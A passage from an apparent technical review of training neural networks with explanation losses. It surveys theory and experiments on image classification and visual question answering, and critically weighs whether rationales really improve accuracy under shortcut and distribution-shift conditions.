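B < σ²(d − r) / (n − d − 1)

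In the example, dropping 49 inputs, which removes signal with variance 0.1, helps only when there are fewer than about 541 training examples. With more examples, the model would gain more by learning from those inputs than by ignoring them. The formula assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that the ones to drop are chosen before seeing the data.

Ross and colleagues also found that an explanation penalty greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed to classify coloured images of 5×5 pixels. Images in one class had four corners of the same colour and three different colours in the top middle, and images in the other class had neither. When the penalty discouraged the network from using any pixels except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Both rules worked equally well on the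 test images, so the penalty can't have helped by removing a misleading cue. When the penalty instead discouraged the network from using the corners, the network was less accurate than one trained without a penalty until there were enough examples. Ross and colleagues suggest that the three-colour rule is harder to learn. A correct rationale can therefore slow learning if it points to a difficult rule.

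### The theory of explanation constraints

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, extend this reasoning beyond linear models. They treat a rationale as a constraint that rules out some of the classifiers a network could become. Let H be the set of all classifiers the network could become, and let φ(h, x) measure how badly classifier h violates the constraint on input x, with zero meaning no violation. H_τ is the set of classifiers in H whose average violation on new inputs is at most τ.

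Rademacher complexity, R_n, measures the size of a set of functions by how well, on average, its best-fitting member can match random labels of +1 and −1 assigned to n inputs. A set that can fit random labels well can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

The learner has n labelled examples and k further inputs with rationales, which don't need labels. It picks the classifier h with the lowest training error among those whose average violation on the k inputs is at most τ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

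err(h) ≤ err(h*_τ₋ε) + 2R_n(H_τ₊ε) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

ε = 2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k)

Here err is the error rate on new data, and h*_τ₋ε is the best classifier with an average violation of at most τ − ε. G is the set of violation functions φ(h, ·), one for each classifier h. The margin ε is needed because k examples show only roughly whether a classifier obeys the constraint in general.

Without a constraint, the corresponding bound is

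err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2R_n(H) + 2√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where h* is the best classifier of all. The constraint makes the complexity term smaller because H_τ₊ε contains fewer classifiers. But it may also exclude h*, which makes the first term larger. As n grows, both complexity terms shrink towards zero and the advantage disappears, as it did in the linear example, while any harm from excluding the best classifier remains.

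The theorem assumes that the labelled examples and the inputs with rationales are independent random draws from the same source as the test data. The constraint must also follow some pattern across inputs. If the rationale for one photograph were unrelated to the rationale for the next, obeying the constraint on k examples would be little evidence that a classifier obeys it on new ones. The learner also has to find the best permitted classifier, which training a deep network doesn't guarantee. The theorem doesn't assume that any classifier is perfect, or that the best classifier overall obeys the constraint.

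The theorem assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data, so it covers only the benefit of narrowing the search. In the snow example, banning x₂ completely raises the lowest achievable in-distribution error from 1.3% to 15.9%. The ban is therefore harmful by the theorem's standard, although it raises accuracy on the shifted test by 30 points.

Pukdee and colleagues calculate the saving for linear models whose inputs lie evenly on a sphere in d dimensions. The constraint is that the model's gradient must point within an angle τ of a known reference direction. This multiplies the standard bound on complexity by

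p sin τ + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf(√d sin τ / √2)

and erf is the error function, which approaches 1 for large values. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small digit image, and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6°), the factor is about 0.10. The standard bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the constrained model needs about a hundredth as many labelled examples to reach the same value. That is a large saving, but it requires someone to know nearly the right answer, since the gradient of a linear model gives the direction of its weights.

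For networks with one hidden layer of m units, the constraint must be even tighter. The gradient must stay within τ of the reference network's gradient almost everywhere, and the bound improves only if τ < 2B/(3m), where B is the maximum total size of the output weights. All these results compare upper bounds on error, so they make an improvement plausible but don't prove it for a particular network.

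Pukdee and colleagues' experiments fit the theory in one respect. In a regression task with a small network, their method of enforcing gradient constraints was clearly best when labels were scarce. With enough labels, self-training, which uses the model's own predictions on unlabelled data and no rationales, did equally well. Simply adding the explanation loss to the task loss worked less well, because the trained network often violated the constraint on new inputs.

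### Learning better features from an extra task

Explanation losses might also improve the features inside a network. To write that a grebe has a red eye, a network needs units that respond to eye colour, and a species classifier that shares those units can use them too. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network made slightly fewer mistakes on birds and x-rays when it also had to predict named concepts, as this account would lead us to expect. Narrowing the search could also explain their result, since requiring a network to predict concepts rules out some networks.

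Verbal explanations may not work this way. Hase and Bansal review four studies from 2018 to 2020 that used written explanations as extra targets, and none found an improvement on the task. Hase and Bansal suggest that a pretrained language model may already contain the information in the explanations, or be able to infer it. The network may also learn the task and the explanations separately, as Wiegreffe and colleagues warned.

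The three possible benefits should affect test accuracy differently. If the loss removes a misleading cue, accuracy should rise on shifted tests and may fall on in-distribution tests, and the gain on shifted tests should persist however many similar training examples there are. If the loss narrows the search, in-distribution accuracy should rise too, but the gain should fade as labelled data accumulate.

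Researchers could test whether the features have improved by discarding the part of the network that writes explanations, freezing the shared layers, and training a simple new classifier on them for a different task. For the birds, this task could depend on eye colour but not on species. Better accuracy would mean that the shared layers now represent eye colour more clearly. The comparison should include a network trained on images with the background removed, because ignoring the background might also help with the new task.

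A further test would give the explanation generator its own separate layers. If the benefit comes from shared features, this change should remove it. Training the network to name each bird's eye colour, without training it to generate explanations, should also produce much the same benefit.

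## Do losses on where a model looks make it more accurate?

The first tests of attribution losses used planted shortcuts. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of every image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. When Rieger and colleagues repeated this test, an ordinary network classified only about 60% of the test digits correctly. Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty raised accuracy to 99%, and a penalty based on contextual decomposition raised it to 97%.

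A shortcut based on the digit's own colour was much harder to remove. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and reversed the colours for the test. The ordinary network and the one with the gradient penalty both got 0.2% right, while the one with the contextual decomposition penalty got 31%.

Rieger and colleagues also studied a shortcut that nobody had planted, the coloured patches in many of the benign skin photographs. Penalising the patches' contribution raised the F1 score for detecting cancer from 0.67 to 0.73. The gain may seem surprising, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the patches could still help identify benign cases. One plausible reason is that a network that recognises half of the benign cases by their patches learns less from them about how benign skin differs from cancerous skin.

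Darrell's group had an early success with image captioning. Captioning models often guessed a person's gender from the surroundings, for instance writing "man" for anyone at a computer. *Women Also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) used people's outlines to hide them in photographs, and penalised the model if it still favoured "man" or "woman". A second loss rewarded confidence when the person was visible. Gender errors fell from about 13% to 7%, and from about 19% to 8% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. However, the first loss applied to what the model wrote about an edited photograph rather than to an attribution map.

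In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) soon questioned whether the maps mattered at all. They trained networks to ignore everything outside a region that an expert had marked. According to Dembinsky and colleagues' summary, this training could raise accuracy when the test data were distributed differently from the training data, and could lower it when they were not. But networks whose attributions moved closer to the marked region did not reliably do better on the shifted data.

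### How much marking is enough?

Drawing an exact outline around every object is expensive. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used rectangular boxes instead and tested how few and how rough the boxes could be. They used PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs in which one picture can contain several kinds of object.

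Their preferred explanation loss is

loss = −(positive attribution inside the boxes) / (all positive attribution)

If 40% of the positive attribution for "horse" falls inside the boxes around horses, the loss is −0.4. Training lowers the loss by moving attribution into the boxes, but the attribution can fall anywhere inside them. An older loss trains the network to spread attribution evenly across the box, including the grass between the horse's legs.

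With boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 pictures), the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, while the F1 score for recognising the objects fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Rao and colleagues also enlarged the boxes by up to 50%. Results with their own loss barely changed, but results with the loss that pushes attribution to fill the box got steadily worse.

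These figures mostly describe the maps. In the best case for accuracy, which occurred in one type of network, F1 rose by 1.4 points and the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by 7.2 points. This comparison favours the guided networks, because the researchers compared a single unguided network with many guided ones, taken from three values of λ and every stage of training. More often, accuracy was somewhat lower when more of the attribution fell inside the boxes, which Rao and colleagues put down to the loss of useful context, such as the road around a car.

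To test the effect of a shift between training and test images, the researchers used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In the training and validation images, every landbird stands in front of land and every waterbird in front of water, but in the test images either bird can appear in either place. The researchers supplied boxes for a random 1% of the training images. They trained the network either to name the type of bird, with a loss that favoured the inside of the box, or to name the background, with a loss that favoured the outside.

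| Training | Waterbirds on land: bird correct | All images: bird correct | Waterbirds on land: background correct | All images: background correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Attribution inside the region | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| Filling the region evenly | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

Bird and background always go together in training, so the two tasks have exactly the same training images and labels. The unguided scores in the first row reflect this. They add up to 100% (43.4% and 56.6%) because the network classifies a waterbird on land by either the bird or the background. The two guided versions differed only in the marked region, and each moved the network's answers in the intended direction, so a few boxes did carry information that the labels lacked. The correction was far from complete, though, since 56.1% is only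 a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

### Clothes on photographs

Each of these studies looked at one or two shortcuts. Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset in which they could vary the kind and strength of the shortcut. They cut out items from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing such as shirts and boots, and pasted each at a random size, angle and position onto a photograph from CIFAR-10. The network had to name the item. Because they had made the pictures themselves, they had a perfect mask for every object.

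They then added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner,
- a background that goes with the item, so that shirts might usually appear in front of ships,
- a colour cast over the whole picture.

The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, depending on the version of the dataset. A fourth version had no shortcut. The in-distribution test kept the same percentage as training, while in the shifted test the shortcut was random and so matched 10% of the time. In the 95% version, a network that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the in-distribution test and 10% on the shifted test. Each version had 20,000 training images and 5,000 images for each test.

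The researchers compared four additions to the ordinary loss. Two of them edit the images and two act on the attribution map.

| Addition | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Object-only views | Naming the item correctly when a uniform colour replaces the background |
| Hidden-object views | Giving all ten classes the same probability when a disc covers the item |
| Outside penalty | Little attribution outside the object |
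| Map matching | An attribution map that resembles the object's mask |

The disc in the second method is larger than the item, so that the shape of the hole doesn't reveal what was there. Hendricks and Burns's captioning loss used the same principle. The last two methods used the input gradient as the attribution map. Dembinsky and colleagues tried each method at five values of λ on two networks, a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a larger vision transformer already trained on a big collection of photographs. They also tried all four methods together.

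As the shortcuts became more reliable in the training data, the unguided ResNet18 did better on the in-distribution test and worse on the shifted one, as planned. The drops on the shifted test were sharpest for the corner square and the colour cast.

Guidance helped mainly where the network had learned a strong shortcut. Object-only views produced average gains of up to 4.8 points on the shifted test and worked best with the corner square and the most reliable backgrounds. The two losses on the attribution map gained at most 1.6 points on average, but they came closer to matching the object-only views with the colour cast. Hidden-object views rarely helped. Combining all four improved some of the results with the corner square, but the separate gains were not additive, and the combination often lowered in-distribution accuracy considerably. The researchers had tuned the four weights one at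 a time, so a joint search might have found a better combination.

Without a shortcut in the training data, none of the methods brought a noteworthy gain. This matters for Darrell's hypothesis because a benefit from narrowing the search, or from learning better features, should show up on a clean dataset. The training set had 2,000 images per class, so the network may have already learned most of what the masks could add from the labels alone. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit with a few hundred images.

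Accuracy on the in-distribution test often stayed level or fell when accuracy on the shifted test rose, especially with the strongest shortcuts. The transformer showed the same overall pattern, but its gains were smaller because it started out more accurate.

### Did the networks use different evidence?

A higher score on the shifted test suggests that a network relies less on the shortcut, but Dembinsky and colleagues also checked this directly. They showed each trained network the item of clothing on a plain background, then the shortcut without the item, and calculated

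object preference = accuracy with only the object − accuracy with only the shortcut

In the second kind of picture, the shortcut always matched the class, so a network that had learned it perfectly could score 100%. With the corner square, the unguided ResNet18 classified pictures more accurately from the shortcut than from the object at every strength, even when the square had matched the class only half the time in training. With the backgrounds and the colour cast, the network began to rely on the shortcut only as the shortcut became more reliable.

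Object-only views shifted this preference towards the object most consistently, and did so in the same settings where they improved accuracy. The losses on the attribution map had smaller, less consistent effects. Hidden-object views sometimes made the network worse at using the shortcut, but often made it worse at recognising the clothes too.

The researchers measured the share of attribution that fell on the object, using six ways of making attribution maps. The outside penalty and map matching raised this share by up to 14 points on average, while object-only views raised it only modestly. So the training methods that improved the maps most were not the ones that improved the network's behaviour most. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

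The results for the six kinds of map suggest how this can happen. Three use gradients, as the training loss did, and improved clearly. The other three, which cover up or remove parts of the picture and record how the output changes, improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. We would expect this if training had partly flattened the gradient at the shortcut without removing the shortcut's influence. A corner square that takes one of a few fixed colours leaves open the same loophole as the black and white patch discussed earlier.

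### Better behaviour and less faithful maps

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful, by removing pixels in the order of their attribution. If a map is right about what matters, removing the highest-scoring pixels first should quickly change the network's answer, and removing the lowest-scoring first should leave it alone for a while. With n steps of removal, the score is

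score = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

where Mᵢ is 1 if the answer is still the same after i steps of removing the most important pixels, and 0 if it has changed. Lᵢ is the same for the least important pixels. The cubed fraction gives the early steps much more weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the answer changes at once when the top quarter of the pixels goes, but survives the loss of the bottom half, the score is 1 + 0.42 = 1.42. A map with exactly the reverse ranking would score −1.42.

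Neither kind of improvement reliably raised this score. The losses on the attribution map sometimes made gradient-based maps more faithful, but they moved attribution onto the object more consistently. Object-only views often lowered the score for ResNet18. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, these views improved accuracy on the shifted test and the preference for the object, but made all six kinds of map less faithful.

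Using all four methods against the strongest corner square raised accuracy on the shifted test. The network recognised more clothes without the square and fewer from the square alone, and the maps showed much more attribution on the clothes. Yet the maps were less faithful than the unguided network's, which had been faithful because they highlighted the square. Dembinsky and colleagues' interpretation is that the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour. The network still depended on the square to some extent, but the maps now largely left it out.

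A person who inspected only the maps would have trusted the second network too much. But the faithfulness score is also limited, because it depends on how the network reacts to pictures with missing pixels, which are unlike anything in its training data. Object-only training changes how a network handles blank areas, which may explain some of the drop.

Dembinsky and colleagues don't reject all losses on attribution maps. They cite work on finding crack tips in metal, where such a loss was useful and the target map came from the physical stress around the crack instead of an outline drawn by a person. Their experiments used only input gradients for guidance and only artificial images, so other attribution maps or natural shortcuts could give different results.

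### Choosing λ on the test images

Dembinsky and colleagues report each method's accuracy on the shifted test using the λ that scored highest on that test. This makes any method look better than it is, because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck. An appendix says they tuned λ on the validation set, but the main text and figure captions consistently say they used the shifted test.

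A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a method has no effect at any of the five values of λ, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. The researchers ran each setting five times and took the median, which varies with a standard deviation of about 0.54 points. The highest of five such medians lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so

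apparent gain ≈ 1.16 × 0.54 ≈ 0.6 points

With a standard deviation of two points between runs, a useless method would seem to gain 1.2 points. Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove this error, since the choice favours the method every time. A gain of 1.6 points could be largely luck, but a gain of 4.8 is too large to explain this way unless the runs varied very widely.

The comparison between methods is more reliable than the comparison with the unguided network. Each method had the same five chances, so all of them benefit, although a method with more erratic results benefits more. The unguided network had no λ to choose, so it didn't get this benefit. The researchers also kept the version of the unguided network with the best validation accuracy, but for the guided networks they kept the version with the lowest total loss, including the explanation loss. If the validation images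 contained the shortcut, selecting by accuracy would favour networks that use it.

The choice of λ has the opposite effect on the results for attribution maps. The 14-point figure comes from networks selected for accuracy, and the maps improved more consistently when the researchers selected for map quality instead. If anything, the contrast between better maps and barely better accuracy is therefore larger than in the headline numbers.

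The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing λ on 2,500 of the shifted test images and reporting accuracy on the other 2,500. Even then, a developer who had labelled examples of the shift could train on them instead.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images seem well suited to these losses because radiologists already mark what they find. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, used VinDr-CXR, a collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays with boxes around the abnormalities. They trained separate networks for each of seven findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, using about 1,000 to 3,000 positive images per finding and as many negative ones. The explanation loss was the share of the map's most active half that lay outside the radiologists' boxes. They trained 224 networks, one for each combination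 of eight losses (seven versions of this loss and an ordinary loss), four explanation weights and seven findings.

Accuracy stayed comparable. The median hardly changed as the explanation weight rose from 0.25 to 1, but the mean drifted down and the results spread out, so strong guidance lowered accuracy on a few of the tasks. In the one task for which Faruqui and Dubey show all of training, the guided network's best accuracy was about one point lower than the ordinary network's. None of the seven versions of the loss stood out for accuracy.

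The choice of λ is of little concern in this study because it reports results for every weight, not only the best one, and all the networks had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Guidance might still have made the networks more reliable at another hospital, with different scanners and different markings on the films, but showing this would require test images that differ from the training images in such ways.

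The effect on the maps is harder to interpret. A larger explanation weight increased the share of all attribution inside the boxes but decreased the share of the most active half inside them, which is the quantity the loss rewards. The printed formula for the loss counts the pixels above a threshold. That count doesn't change when a weight in the network changes slightly, so ordinary training could not reduce it. The program presumably used the map's values instead, but the formula as printed doesn't explain the results.

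### Letting a second network draw the mask

Two recent papers present methods that don't need hand-drawn regions, and both report gains on test data that differs from the training data. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALIGN, which uses a second, small network to draw the masks and alternates between two steps. In the first, the small network is trained to find a region that makes the classifier confident of the correct label when only that region is visible, and unsure when the region is missing. Extra loss terms keep the mask small and smooth. In the second, the classifier trains on its usual loss and on an explanation loss that compares its attribution map with the mask. Another term uses mixed pairs of images from the same class and requires their attribution maps to mix in the same way.

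Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and on Terra Incognita, which contains pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations. In-distribution, ALIGN was more accurate than all six rival methods on three of the four collections and three of the four locations. To find out what the masks contributed, they replaced them with outlines from a general segmentation model, which divides any picture into objects, and with the brightness of each pixel, which contains no information about the object. The table gives their accuracy figures, averaged over the four parts of each dataset.

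| Target for the attribution map | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| None (no explanation loss) | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Outlines from the segmentation model | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Brightness | 86.4% | 78.4% |
| Masks learned with the classifier | 87.4% | 81.0% |

Only the learned masks improved average accuracy over training without an explanation loss, by half a point on VLCS and by 2.3 points on Terra Incognita. The classifier itself helps to shape those masks, so they aren't rationales in the sense of reasons supplied by a person. Both substitutes, the outlines and the brightness targets, did slightly worse than no explanation loss, and on VLCS the outlines did worse than brightness. These averages don't support the claim by Hong and colleagues that even the substitutes improved on training without an explanation loss, which they take as support for explanations as supervision.

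In the shifted tests, the network was trained on one collection or location and tested on another. On VLCS, ALIGN was the most accurate method in 8 of 12 such pairs. It averaged 65.9% over all 12, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. When tested on Caltech101, it gained 6.6 points after training on LabelMe but lost 7.6 after training on SUN09. The longer version of *From Attribution to Action* (2025) includes the same test for Terra Incognita, where ALIGN was the most accurate in only 1 of 12 pairs. It averaged 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training and 34.5% for SGDrop, a rival that also uses attribution maps in training. The claim that ALIGN consistently beats its rivals outside its training distribution therefore holds for one dataset at most.

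It is also unclear whether the comparison was fair. Hong and colleagues tuned ALIGN's four loss weights by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest, with a different part held out each time. *From Attribution to Action* describes no such search for the other methods. The tables also don't show how much results varied over repeated runs, and a difference of half a point can easily come from the random starting weights.

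### Pushing two maps apart

The second method, eX2L, needs a label for the shortcut instead of a mask. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) train two networks side by side in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*. For pictures of birds, one learns to name the bird and the other to name the background. An explanation loss penalises the first network when its attribution map resembles the second's, on the assumption that whatever helps to recognise the background is a shortcut for recognising the bird. Training takes about twice as long as usual.

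The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, in which researchers divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and report the lowest group accuracy. The table shows it for Waterbirds, in a version whose training images include some birds outside their usual habitat, and for the hardest part of Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures in which the backgrounds behind dog breeds change between training and test. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

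| Method | How it samples training images | Waterbirds | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | At random | 23.7 ± 21.1% | 54.9 ± 2.5% |
| GroupDRO | Equally from each group | 86.0 ± 1.2% | 54.4 ± 1.4% |
| DANN | Equally from each environment | 85.4 ± 0.8% | 55.4 ± 9.3% |
| eX2L, best version | Equally from each group | 87.5 ± 0.6% | 66.3 ± 8.7% |

GroupDRO and DANN both train without explanations. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and DANN trains the network so that its features don't reveal which environment an image came from.

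Most of the gap between ordinary training and eX2L on Waterbirds probably comes from equal sampling rather than attribution maps. Equal sampling trains the network on waterbirds on land as often as waterbirds on water, which by itself weakens the shortcut. Medina and colleagues ran eX2L with both equal and random sampling in a preliminary test. The version in the table reached 85.7% on the validation images with equal sampling and 53.4% with random sampling, and another version fell from 85.7% to 18.1%. They didn't report ordinary training with equal sampling, the comparison that would show what the explanation loss adds. eX2L's lead over GroupDRO, which also samples equally, is 1.5 points.

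Spawrious offers better evidence. GroupDRO did no better there than ordinary training, so equal sampling is unlikely to account for eX2L's lead of about 12 points over it. But the results varied a great deal between runs. With three runs each, the standard error of the 10.9-point difference between eX2L and DANN is

√(8.7²/3 + 9.3²/3) ≈ 7.4 points

so the lead is only about one and a half standard errors. It also depends on how eX2L measures the resemblance between two maps. Of five measures that Medina and colleagues tested fully, two gave worst-group accuracies above 60%, and the other three gave 54.1%, 46.1% and 38.0%, all below ordinary training. With a larger and newer network, the lead over GroupDRO shrank to 2.8 points.

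Medina and colleagues were more careful than most about tuning. They gave every method 20 random trials over published ranges of settings and chose the final version by the mean of average and worst-group accuracy on validation images, not test images. eX2L still had an advantage, because they had first compared 11 measures of similarity between maps on two of the datasets and reported the best five. On photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, eX2L only matched GroupDRO. Both hair colour and gender show around the head, so training the maps to differ can also steer the network away from the hair.

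### Losses that test the output

Another recent design comes closer to the object-only views that worked best for Dembinsky and colleagues. *Where Not to Learn* divides a picture into regions and looks for the few that matter most to the decision. It scores a set of regions S by

score(S) = p(correct label, with only S visible) + 1 − p(correct label, with S hidden)

If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 from a patch of grass alone, and 0.4 once the grass is removed, the grass scores 0.8 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.4. The explanation loss penalises background only when this search finds that it affects the decision. Training lowers the top region's score if that region lies outside the object, and reduces what any later region outside the object adds to the total.

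This is still a loss on an attribution, but the attribution is computed from the network's outputs on edited pictures. To lower the grass's score, training has to reduce the network's confidence in "dog" when only the grass is shown, or raise it when the grass is removed. Training can't reduce the loss by flattening a gradient while leaving those outputs unchanged.

The paper reports higher accuracy in image classification, over three runs, and in a small single-run study of AI agents that click buttons on a screen. When the researchers drew the maps with methods not used in training, the maps also matched the marked objects better in most cases. The comparison included networks given the same masks but no attribution loss, because a mask can improve training simply by showing where the object is.

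## Is it the explanation that causes the gain?

Any extra loss changes how a network trains, so a network with an explanation loss may become more accurate even if the explanations contribute nothing. Researchers on visual question answering argued over this for several years and tested it by training networks on deliberately meaningless explanations.

### A test that punishes guessing

A network can answer many VQA questions without looking at the picture. If most "what sport" questions in the training data have the answer "tennis", then "tennis" is a good guess for a new one. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", to make such guesses fail. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the…" questions whose answer is "white", and put each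 group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. The kinds of picture are the same in both.

A network given only the question scored 43.0% on the ordinary VQA v2 dataset but 16.0% on VQA-CP v2, which contains the same questions divided differently. Accuracy also fell for networks given the picture as well, from 59.7% to 36.3% for MCB and from 51.6% to 27.5% for a neural module network. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the module network's second network, which processes the question, had learned the common answers.

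### HINT and self-critical reasoning

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to solve the problem by training a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Their rationales were attention maps from an earlier study, in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The maps covered about 6% of the VQA data. The network, UpDn, first detects objects and other regions, then answers from those. HINT gives each region a human score

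human score = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in is the average human attention inside the region's box and E_out the average outside it. The network's own score for a region, α, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The explanation loss looks for pairs of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people:

explanation loss = Σ |α_r′ − α_r|

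Suppose the question is what colour the bananas are, and people looked more at the bananas than at the market stall. If the network scores the bananas 0.2 and the stall 0.5, this pair adds 0.3 to the loss. If the network scores the bananas higher, the pair adds nothing.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on VQA v2 from 62.9% to 63.4%. When the researchers applied the same loss to the network's attention weights instead of its gradients, accuracy on VQA-CP did not improve (39.4%). They argue that later layers can ignore a region even if the network attends to it. To check this, they hid regions one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

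Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a network can rely on the right object and still give the wrong answer. Bedrooms are common in the VQA-CP training data and bathrooms are rare, so a network may respond to a sink by answering "bedroom". Their method has two losses. One rewards the network if the object with the most influence on the correct answer is among those the rationale picks out. The other applies to wrong answers that the network prefers to the correct one:

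self-critical loss = Σ w(a) × (S(a, v) − S(correct answer, v))

S(a, v) is the influence of the key object v on answer a. The weight w(a) is small if a means nearly the same as the correct answer, as "cattle" does for "cow". In the example, training reduces the sink's influence on "bedroom" relative to its influence on "bathroom".

With written rationales from VQA-X, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.5%, and with attention maps it rose to 49.2%. Wu and Mooney also tried a version without human rationales, which matched nouns in the question and answer to objects in the picture. It scored 48.5%, so the human rationales added at most one point to a gain of nearly ten.

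The gain also varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4% on yes-or-no questions, fell by a point on counting questions, and rose by only two points on everything else. The overall scores imply that about 30% of the test questions were yes-or-no, so those questions would account for about nine of the ten points gained.

### The same gain from meaningless cues

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated both methods with wrong rationales. For irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the network learned to rely on what people had ignored. For random cues, they drew a number between 0 and 1 for each region, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

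| Cues | HINT | Self-critical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human cues agreed with the irrelevant and random versions on 90–92% of questions, compared with 84% for ordinary UpDn.

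Human cues slightly improved the networks' explanations but not their accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the region that influenced it most was not among the three that mattered most to people. By this measure, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of self-critical reasoning's were badly grounded with human cues, and the shares were higher with meaningless cues.

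They concluded that the added loss acted as a regulariser, meaning that it kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. HINT lowered accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. Forgetting the common training answers helps on VQA-CP, because those answers are wrong in the test. It should hurt on VQA v2, where the common answers stay the same, and both methods lowered accuracy there from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight gain on VQA v2, but they had continued training on all the questions, including those without attention maps.

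To test this account, Shrestha and colleagues designed a loss that uses no cues at all. It trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

total loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ × BCE(scores, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. With λ set to 1, the extra term raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, and to 48.2% when applied to all of it.

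A short calculation shows how little this loss can teach. If an answer is right in a share y of similar cases, ordinary training pushes its score towards y. With the extra term on all the data, the best score is

y / (1 + λ)

so with λ = 1 every score is halved and their order stays the same. A flexible enough network that trained to the end would give the same answers as before. The gain must therefore come from the limits of the network or from where training stops.

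*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020), whose team included all three researchers who ran the cue experiments, found that the stopping point does have a large effect on yes-or-no and counting questions. It also found that VQA-CP has a loophole, because answers common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A program that did not use the picture and picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training, got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 72% for self-critical reasoning. A large gain on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a network has started to use the picture.

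The choice of training questions may also have contributed to the gain. Teney and colleagues noted that the answers to training questions with attention maps are distributed more like the test answers, so further training on these questions could help regardless of the cues. This can't explain why the loss without cues worked, but it could have contributed to the results for HINT.

### VisFIS and its random control

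In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted that earlier methods had not learned much from human rationales, but argued that a better method could. VisFIS adds four terms to the task loss: sufficiency (object-only views), uncertainty (hidden-object views), invariance (the outside penalty) and alignment (map matching). Dembinsky and colleagues later tried the same four terms on pictures of clothes, where combining them gave no consistent benefit.

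Ying and colleagues made their own shifted tests from three datasets: GQA; CLEVR-XAI, which adds exact object masks to CLEVR-style scenes; and VQA-HAT, which pairs VQA questions with attention maps. They chose the settings on held-out questions that resembled the training data, not on the shifted tests. Their main VQA-HAT results exclude yes-or-no and counting questions. Each cell in the table gives in-distribution accuracy followed by shifted accuracy.

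| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% / 36.8% | 51.8% / 31.8% | 37.5% / 28.8% |
| Random objects hidden, no rationales | 71.7% / 39.1% | 51.6% / 31.7% | 38.0% / 29.3% |
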